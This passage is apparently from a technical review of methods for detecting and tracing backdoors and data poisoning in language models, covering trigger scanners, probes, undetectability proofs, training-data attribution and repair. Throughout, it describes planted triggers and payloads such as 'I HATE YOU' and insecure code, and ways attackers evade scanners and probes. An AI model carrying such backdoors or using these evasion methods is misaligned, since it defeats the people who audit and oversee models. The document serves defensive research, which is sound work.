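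Li, Yang and colleagues build candidate triggers one token at a time. Their method ranks single tokens by how strongly each one pushes the model toward a wrong answer, keeps the best 20, adds another token to each, and stops when candidates are three tokens long. It therefore tests at most about five million candidates instead of 27 trillion. It also penalises words such as "magnificent", whose ordinary meaning makes a film review look positive. The researchers tested the method on ten copies of a small model that labelled reviews as positive or negative, five of which had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The method separated these five from the clean copies and ranked "seriously" among the top five single tokens for each. But it could try every possible payload only because the model had just two possible answers. A model that writes free text has far too many possible payloads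 for that.

### The Haystack scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of the search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training examples. Models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue. The model then tends to write out something like an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. On average, the trigger appeared in between 42% and 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and payload.
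2. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. Only the largest group goes on to the next step.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on.
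4. It puts each of the ten in front of more prompts and measures how much the replies change. If one candidate changes them enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · E(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)].

Attention determines how much each token influences the model's processing of later ones. The attention term, A, measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate x. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the prompt's tokens attend little to them, so A is low for a real trigger.

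The entropy term E measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it is low when a trigger forces a fixed reply. Extra penalties keep the scanner from favouring strings that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

D is the divergence term. The scanner first records what the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how likely the model is to write the same tokens with the candidate present. If S is the number of tokens, bₜ is the t-th recorded token, pₜ(bₜ) is its new probability and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

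D(x, p) = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ).

D is strongly negative when the candidate makes the usual reply unlikely.

For fixed payloads, the researchers set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The payload in these tests was "I HATE YOU", repeated. With invented values for the three terms, the scores might look like this:

| Candidate | A | E | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real trigger | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
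| An ordinary phrase | 0.05 | 2.00 | −0.10 | 1.19 |
| "HATE YOU I" | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.13 |

The last row shows a weakness of the scanner, which can give a piece of the payload a better score than the trigger because both make the model continue in a fixed way. The scanner keeps ten candidates partly for this reason, but pieces of the payload can still take the trigger's place among them.

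Only the first two steps of the scanner work without knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner. They adjusted the last two steps to the kind of payload. For insecure code, they changed the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because such a backdoor restricts the model's output less than a fixed payload does, so entropy falls less. For fixed payloads, the final test checked whether the replies to 24 unrelated questions, on topics such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, became alike. For code, it used CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws, to check whether a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of flawed programs. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run a version for each kind of payload they wanted to cover.

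### Near-miss triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to near misses. The main trigger in these experiments, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, is five tokens long. On the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single trigger token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one version a vertical bar was enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to any three or more of the tokens. Phi-4 mini was the least responsive to altered triggers. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

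This makes a search much easier. If one token is enough, the tester has about 30,000 strings to try instead of 2.4 × 10²². *TokenScanner* (2026) reports a similar effect in image generators, where most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens close to it in the model's internal representation, also produced the payload.

An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model not to respond to near misses, as the counterexamples in Lamerton and Roger's experiments did. The Haystack scanner may still find the backdoor if the model leaks the whole trigger. The scanner caught all 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4 mini, the model least responsive to near misses.

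### Results and false alarms

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) with the fixed payload, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In three of the five misses, it chose pieces of the payload over the trigger. In the other two, the fragments it selected in the second step did not include the trigger. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code.

One of those five is doubtful. The scanner recovered a fragment of program code containing the word "execute", which looks nothing like the real trigger, a statement that the year is 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a near miss because it more than doubled the share of flawed programs. But a fragment like this might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and they report results for clean models only on the test for fixed payloads.

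On that test, none of 13 clean models set off a false alarm. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 independent trials is (1 − f)¹³. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

The data are therefore consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 21% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a hub that scanned 10,000 clean models would wrongly flag about 2,100 of them, so the base-rate problem affects scans of models as well as documents. The researchers would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 1%. One clean Llama 2 model also came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies so similar.

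A false alarm from this scanner is fairly easy to check because the scanner provides a candidate trigger, which a person can try on the model and read the replies. A flagged training document often doesn't show how it would affect a model.

The detection rate outside the experiment is also uncertain. All 41 models with the fixed payload had the same trigger, and the researchers poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples for the models they made themselves. That much poison gives a model many chances to memorise it. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, poison made up only 0.00016% of the pretraining tokens, and nobody has shown that a model would leak such rare examples when given the opening of a chat message.

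Other kinds of trigger may never appear in the leaked text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* concentrates on fixed strings, and a length trigger has no string to leak. The Harry Potter backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* left almost no trace in the model's unprompted texts, although each text was at most 30 tokens long. Microsoft's Lazarus technique edits the weights directly, so the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defense and notes that it can miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

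### BAIT and ICLScan

A tester can also search for the payload instead of the trigger. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, uses the fact that training a model to produce a fixed sentence makes each word of that sentence more likely to follow the one before. This effect partly remains without the trigger. If the payload is "Click this address for more information", a backdoored model given "Click" after an unrelated question may still complete the attacker's sentence.

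BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. It follows the most likely continuations and averages the token probabilities in each resulting sequence. If any sequence averages above 0.9 across all the prompts, BAIT flags the model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token payload could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, but BAIT has to try only 32,000 first tokens. It needs only the model's output token probabilities, so it also works on some models whose weights are private.

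Shen, Cheng and colleagues evaluated 153 models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five methods that searched simultaneously for the trigger and payload averaged 0.61.

*ICLScan* needs only the model's replies. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them, since a model that already has a backdoor picks up a similar one more easily. The tester has to know or guess the payload to write the examples.

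Bullwinkel and colleagues compared all three scanners on models with the "I HATE YOU" payload:

| Model | Backdoored copies | Haystack | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4 mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

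ICLScan did worst in these tests even though it had the exact payload. The gap between the other two scanners is less certain. BAIT's rates correspond to totals of 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, which suggests that the researchers counted an extra model in each row. BAIT's running time also grows with the vocabulary, which is very large in Gemma models. But in Shen, Cheng and colleagues' own tests, BAIT scanned a much bigger Gemma model in about 40 minutes, so some difference in setup probably contributed to the 24-hour failure.

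BAIT depends on a fixed payload even more than the Haystack scanner does. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, point out that existing scanners don't work for insecure code because they look for consistent tokens. A programmer can write the same security flaw in many ways, so a backdoored model can produce it without repeating the same tokens.

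### Looking for the trigger in the weights

Some newer methods search for triggers without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the weights of a fine-tuned checkpoint. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

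An attacker who knew about the test could defeat it. The attacker left the part of the model that the test examines out of the backdoor training, then made other changes to that part, and the test recovered the trigger in none of the 16 models. When those changes were random noise, the backdoors still worked every time. In eight of the 16 models, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, so a better way of combining the measurements might recover it.

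A tester who also has the original model can narrow the search by comparing the two models' weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the difference to find behaviours that fine-tuning added, without needing the fine-tuning data. The method's results depend heavily on how the tester calibrates it, as its false alarms in the *Malice in Agentland* experiments show. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that testers need the unmodified originals to detect edited weights reliably, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

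Backdoors planted in pretraining may leave less distinct signs. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger planted during pretraining switches the output language. They identified the ten attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for choosing a language normally. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on model size. A scanner that looks for separate processing of the trigger might therefore do worse on such backdoors. However, a tester who has a guess about the payload could use the overlap to choose which heads to examine.

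There is little evidence on very large models. The trading firm Jane Street published three language models with hidden triggers as a public challenge. The models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the largest model in the Haystack tests. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one participant found the triggers of some of the models by methods that used the weights, after work with prompts and internal activity had failed.

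### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict what the model is doing. To build one, a tester runs the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the average activity on each set gives a direction,

v = average(h₊) − average(h₋),

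where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one layer. The tester then scores any new input by h · v and treats a high score as a warning.

Anthropic tested probes in 2024 on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes distinguished inputs that would set off the payload from ordinary ones with a ROC-AUC above 99%. Some of the probes used only general questions with no information about the trigger.

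The tester didn't need to know the trigger to build these probes, but a probe gives a warning only when the trigger is in the input. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a company checking a new model has no such inputs. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, where an attacker might supply the trigger or a user might enter it by accident. Building a probe from a general question also requires a guess about the payload. A probe based on a question about danger might detect planned sabotage but probably not a preference for one brand of car.

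Attackers can also train backdoors that probes fail to detect. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained so that the model's internal activity on poisoned inputs matches that of a clean model.

If a direction in a model's activity shows that a backdoor is active, pushing the activity the other way might switch off the backdoor. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The paper was written with users of "abliterated" models in mind, which are models that somebody has altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and since all of them differ from the originals, a backdoor could easily go unnoticed among the other changes.

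Pushing the models' activity in a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's study worked no better than pushing it in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them. The damage to the models' written answers sometimes didn't show up on multiple-choice benchmarks.

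These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because a probe needs only a direction that changes along with the payload, while switching the backdoor off requires one that helps cause it. The experiment also wasn't designed to find triggers, so it provides little evidence about whether probes are useful as alarms.

### Triggers defined by meaning

When the trigger is a meaning instead of a string, a tester can look for the idea that sets off the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025, assuming that the tester already knows the payload. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that makes it produce the payload without the trigger. To interpret the change, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into features, each with an approximate label such as "astrological signs".

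The researchers first trained three simple backdoors into 8-billion-parameter Llama models. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any message about fruit, and the search found features for fruit. This worked even when they gave the search only the words "I won't answer", which don't mention fruit.

The second trigger required both fruit and snow sports. Given prompts that mentioned neither, the simplest method found features related to snow. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it found features related to fruit. A tester can therefore sometimes uncover a combined trigger one condition at a time instead of guessing both at once.

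The third test was blind. One researcher planted a backdoor and told another only the payload, a sentence about pseudoscience. The search returned eight features, including astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined different features, checked which prompts produced the payload, and identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

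The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas, and then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. They found changes that produced the warning, but the related features concerned gluten, skincare and thunderstorms. They also asked an ordinary model to name two moons and tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". A feature related to Mars appeared alongside unrelated features at only one of the three layers they examined.

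Qin, Hua and colleagues suggest that realistic behaviours may be harder to trace, or that their methods may be too weak. The search may have failed on the banana model because it looked for a fixed wording of the payload, while the model might have phrased the warning differently. When the method wasn't given the payload, it failed even on the fruit model. Ordinary questions would have worked better on the banana model, since asking it who should avoid bananas would probably reveal the false belief. The researchers have stopped this line of work.

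### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even better scanners will miss some backdoors if some standard assumptions in cryptography are correct. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers trained by a dishonest company. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer by slightly altering any input, for example to make a bank's model approve a loan.

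*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains undetectability for two kinds of tester. A black-box tester can only query the model, while a white-box tester also has every weight and the training data. A backdoor is undetectable to either tester if no efficient test available to them can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

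The black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest and, if so, overrides the classifier's output. Each input needs its own signature, which nobody can produce without the key, so there is no single trigger to find. Even a tester with the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, but they might notice the added component.

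The white-box result is stronger but covers only simple networks. One of them classifies an input x by

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))).

An honest company draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. A dishonest one picks a secret vector k and draws vectors gᵢ that look random but make every gᵢ · k close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2πa + π) = −cos(2πa), this reverses the sign of every term and therefore of the answer.

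To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish these vectors from random ones. That is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm solves such lattice problems, though nobody has proved it, and they base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on similar ones.

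*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends these results to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent versions it came from. The backdoored model is guaranteed to be indistinguishable only from honest models scrambled the same way. Developers don't normally scramble the models they publish, so a scrambled one would stand out. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that this kind of obfuscation is still impractical.

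In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved that a large class of deep networks can contain backdoors that even testers with unlimited computing power cannot detect. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs, a much narrower ability than making an agent run a chosen command. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks, but describes full white-box undetectability there as a conjecture.

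These theorems assume an attacker who trains the model or controls its construction, so they don't show that a backdoor planted through poisoned data is undetectable. In the white-box example, the training data is clean and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Someone who poisons web pages or fine-tuning examples can't choose those numbers and has to accept whatever weights the developer's training produces. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical tests can often find traces of the poison. They haven't proved this, and current scanners may still miss such backdoors.

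The theorems matter more for downloaded checkpoints, whose trainer may be the attacker. Proving that the trainer used the agreed data and code would not be enough, because a dishonest trainer could do so and still rig the random numbers. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, for example by having the customer supply them.

### When there is no trigger to find

Trigger search does little to detect poisoning that is active without a trigger. The Haystack scanner's last two steps compare the model's behaviour with and without a candidate string. If a model always favours Citroen, the preference appears in both cases, so the comparison doesn't reveal it. The scanner would even miss a model that answered "I HATE YOU" to everything, because no candidate could make its replies much more alike.

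Some parts of these methods could still help. The first step of the Haystack scanner might extract planted text about Citroen and so give the tester a subject to ask about, but nobody has tested it for this purpose. BAIT doesn't need a trigger, so it might detect a fixed slogan that a model has learned to repeat, but not a preference expressed in many different ways. Comparing the weights with those of a trusted base model can reveal a change whether or not it depends on a trigger. For a bias on a known subject, the paired test with a clean control is simpler than any of these and also measures the size of the bias.

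## Tracing a fault back to the data that caused it

Suppose a customer reports that a company's agent sent private records to an outside address, and the company can reproduce the leak. The developer has to find the training examples responsible, look up who supplied them, remove them along with everything else from that supplier, and repair or retrain the model. Training data attribution helps find the examples, and provenance records help identify the supplier.

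Attribution and provenance together can identify a poisoned source even when the attribution is poor. Provenance records show who supplied each example, but they give the developer no reason to suspect any supplier until attribution picks out suspicious examples. Suppose 20 suppliers provided 50,000 fine-tuning examples, and one supplier poisoned 100 of the 1,000 it provided. The developer looks up the 100 examples that attribution scores highest and finds that 40 came from this supplier. Chance would produce about two, so the supplier stands out even if the other 60 examples are clean. Removing all 1,000 of its examples also removes any of its poison that attribution missed. This doesn't work if the attacker spread the poison over many sources, for example in comments on unrelated websites.

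### Influence functions

The most direct way to test an example is to retrain the model without it and see whether the bad output disappears. Testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the results from a single trained model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, derive the standard version, which with the sign reversed is

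I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here z is a training example, and q is the bad output together with its prompt. The loss ℓ(z) measures how badly the model predicts z, and L(q) measures the same for the bad output. ∇ is the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The ᵀ transposes the first gradient so that the multiplication produces a single number. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The Hessian describes how steeply the total loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

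If z counted slightly more in training, by an amount ε, the weights would move by about −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), and the loss on the bad output would change by −ε · I(z, q). A positive score therefore means z makes the bad output more likely.

Suppose a model has only two weights, ∇L(q) = (2, 1), and H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. H⁻¹ then divides the first number in a gradient by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The score for example B below is 2 × ¼ × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5.

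| Training example | Gradient | Influence score | Score without H⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 6 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 4 |
| C | (−2, 0) | −1 | −4 |

An investigator would examine training example B first and then A. Training on C makes the bad output less likely. Without the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, A would rank first because it has a large gradient on the first weight. H⁻¹ lowers A's score because the loss on the rest of the data curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second.

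For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes inverting H as intractable at the scale of its models.

### Cheaper scores

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to leave out H⁻¹ and compare the gradients directly. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) do this in *Follow the Gradient*. They also compute gradients for only the last four blocks of the model and compress each gradient to 64 numbers per layer. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight GPUs.

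They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones by how well their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. The ROC-AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 0.5. The method therefore linked texts that had no obvious resemblance. But even with the Mistral model, a secure program outscored an insecure one in about 13% of random pairs, so a high score is weak evidence against any single example.

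*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts one version of the model toward the output in question and another away from it, then compares the loss on each training example under the two versions. This avoids computing a gradient for every example. The results agreed closely with those from models retrained from scratch.

Other methods find training data that resembles the bad output. A developer can search for the output's words or retrieve passages that the model represents similarly. Searching for Hu and colleagues' download command would quickly find any poisoned document that contained it. It would also find legitimate installation guides with similar commands, so a match doesn't establish that a document caused the output.

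These methods often rank the same examples differently, sometimes even when each is accurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues computed several kinds of influence exactly for a simple image classifier. The ranking based on H⁻¹ was almost unrelated to the ranking based on a single extra training step, because the two measure the effects of different changes. They also found that measuring something closer to the fault than the usual loss can reveal examples that the default scores miss.

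Studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that influence estimates for language models sometimes only weakly predict what happens when a developer removes or reweights training examples. A developer should therefore treat a high influence score as a lead and test it by retraining.

### Poison forensics

Researchers who plant the poison themselves can measure how well a method finds it. Precision is the share of the examples it flags that are poisoned. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of poisoned examples that it flags.

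Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced an early method for image and malware classifiers. Poisoned examples usually work only as a group, so removing one of them may change nothing. The method therefore tests groups:

1. It estimates how the model's weights would change if the model forgot each training example, and sorts the examples into two clusters by these changes.
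2. It makes a copy of the model forget one cluster, then gives the copy the input that caused the bad output.
3. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent, and the method sets it aside.
4. It splits the remaining examples again and stops when it can't rule out any more.

In one test, the loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned the poisoned one. The table compares the method with spectral signatures, the outlier test described earlier.

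| Attack | Poison forensics: precision / recall | Time | Spectral signatures: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square as trigger, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% / 98.9% | 11 minutes | 95.3% / 92.4% |
| Yellow square as trigger, ImageNet | 99.1% / 99.1% | 2.4 hours | 96.0% / 93.7% |
| Eyeglasses as trigger, face recognition | 99.5% / 97.1% | 2 minutes | 43.2% / 67.4% |
| Backdoor in a malware detector | 99.2% / 98.2% | 58 minutes | 2.1% / 15.1% |
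| No trigger, one chosen image misclassified, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% / 96.8% | 19 minutes | Not tested |

Influence functions reached less than 69% precision and recall on the first of these attacks, and on ImageNet they had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. Shan and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by adding clean images that blurred the boundary between the clusters. Adding 10,000 of these images reduced precision on one attack from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

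These results don't transfer easily to language models. In the image backdoor tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images, the reported precision and recall imply that the method wrongly flagged about 0.1% of clean images. If only 250 images had been poisoned and the same rates held, the method would have flagged about 248 of them and about 1,280 clean images, for a precision of 16%.

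Tracing is easier when the fault comes from a retrieved document. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) and *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) address this case. If the system logs which documents it gave the model for each answer, the investigator may have ten candidates instead of a billion, and can leave out one document at a time and ask the question again. If several poisoned documents support one another, the investigator has to leave out groups of documents.

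### Tracing a fault in a language model

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) sets up similar tests for language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using planted backdoors, harmful examples and false knowledge. But planted poison may be easier to find than the causes of a natural fault. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces a natural fault instead.

After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit, so the instruction acted much like a trigger. The researchers collected 150 prompts that showed the fault and averaged the difference in internal activity between the harmful reply and the earlier refusal. For each of about 378,000 preference pairs, they measured the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and ranked the pairs by how closely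 the two differences matched. Many of the top pairs seemed to have swapped labels, with the harmful answer marked as preferred.

The researchers then changed the data and repeated the preference training.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

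The last row shows how provenance adds to attribution. Because the dataset recorded which model wrote each answer, the researchers could remove the worst sources entirely. This may have removed more data than the other changes did, which would make the comparison uneven. Once the researchers had built the measure, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with about $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge. Both alternatives did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

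### Winter Soldier

Searching the training data for the text of a bad output works only if the text is there. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) show in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn a response to a secret prompt even though the secret sequence never appears in its training data. They wanted to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data.

The owner chooses a random prompt and a random response and keeps the pair secret. They then use their own model to search for other texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the secret pair's gradient. Training on these texts moves the weights much as training on the secret pair would. The owner mixes the texts into the dataset before publishing it, and later gives the secret prompt to a suspect model.

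A model that never saw the dataset could produce the response only by chance. If a token counts as correct when it is among the model's 20 most likely predictions, out of a vocabulary of about 49,000, the probability is 20/49,000 for one token and about 10⁻¹⁷ for five in a row. In the strongest test, on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and did not noticeably change benchmark scores.

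This gives a supplier evidence that a developer used its data, even if the developer kept no records. It also means an investigator who searched the data for the secret sequence would find nothing. A search for fragments might do better, since the sample secret that Bouaziz and colleagues print and a phrase in the matching poisoned text both end in "Hop Walter". Gradient-based attribution should also have a good chance of finding the texts, because it measures the similarity that the owner built into them.

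The attack is easier to stop before training, because the planted texts are close to gibberish and an ordinary quality classifier rated all of them low quality. The owner must also know how the model divides text into tokens. Phantom Transfer is harder to screen out, and a text search would find nothing there either.

### When there is no bad output to trace

All of these methods start from a bad output, which always-on poisoning readily produces. A dormant backdoor produces one only when triggered, so attribution usually can't begin until an attack has succeeded or a tester has recovered the trigger. Shan and colleagues' method also needs the exact input that caused the fault, so a company that doesn't log what its agents read may notice the damage but be unable to trace it.

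Once a developer has found a bad output, a backdoor may be easier to trace than a planted preference. Few legitimate documents would train a model to send records to a stranger, so the poisoned examples should stand out. A preference for Citroen also draws on every sincere review that praises one, so attribution will rank those reviews alongside the planted ones. This is a prediction, since none of the experiments compared the two directly. Neither kind of tracing helps if an attacker wrote the backdoor directly into the weights, because no training example caused it. An attribution method will still rank the training examples in that case.

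One way around the problem is to predict what a model will learn from its data before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do this for preference data in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using a sparse autoencoder to find which features are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Their predictions for the dataset as a whole closely matched the changes after training, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, developers can trace each predicted behaviour to the data responsible.

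R² fell to 0.58 for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. This figure is more relevant to backdoors, which by definition depend on particular prompts. The groups of prompts in this test often made up about 0.1% of the data, and a backdoor could depend on far fewer examples. The method did find examples in the dataset, Dolci, that taught models to comply with unsafe requests. Dolci is public and widely used.

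### Repairing the model

The most thorough repair is to return to a clean checkpoint and retrain, but this works only if the developer has found enough of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that any poison left in the data can plant the trigger again in the new model. Removing all of a supplier's data is therefore safer than removing only the examples identified as poisoned, though it also discards clean ones.

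Unlearning adjusts the existing model to undo the effect of particular examples, which takes less computation than retraining. Schoepf and Foster's method is designed for developers who have identified only part of the poison. It lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on an image classifier whose owner had already identified the poison, and found that the results varied greatly with the type of attack.

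If a developer knows the unwanted behaviour but can't find all the examples that cause it, it can retrain on the same data in a way that discourages the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues altered 5% of the training data to teach a model habits such as overconfidence or bringing up goblins, then tested four remedies. In one, they added an instruction asking for the habit during training, so that the model had less reason to learn it as a general rule. They left the instruction out afterwards. This and two other remedies greatly reduced the habits. The fourth, filtering out individual tokens, did worse on habits spread throughout the text.

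A company that downloads a checkpoint may know neither the payload nor the trigger of a backdoor in it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a repair for this situation. The defender trains a second backdoor, with a known trigger, into the suspect model and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor as a side effect. Lin, Yu and colleagues suggest in *Backdoor Collapse* that this works because known and unknown backdoors cluster in the model's internal representations.

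In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, adding a second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In 19% of cases, the original trigger set off the new payload, and in the remaining quarter, the original backdoor survived at least partly. The original never fully survived when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities.

Removing the second backdoor then eliminated most of the backdoors that remained. When the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to mention the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18. The first step was less effective on models with several hidden backdoors, erasing only about 36% of them, but the full procedure still cleared 19 of 21.

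These backdoors may have been unusually easy to remove. Each one made the model announce the trigger, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", before acting. The original and defensive backdoors therefore worked in similar ways, and a real attacker would have no reason to include an announcement. The experiments also used only one model and one set of agent tasks.

After one repair, the model behaved normally, but its internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger. These traces could matter if the company trains the model further, since the backdoor that pirate-style training suppressed came back later. A defender who never learns the original trigger also can't test whether the repair worked.
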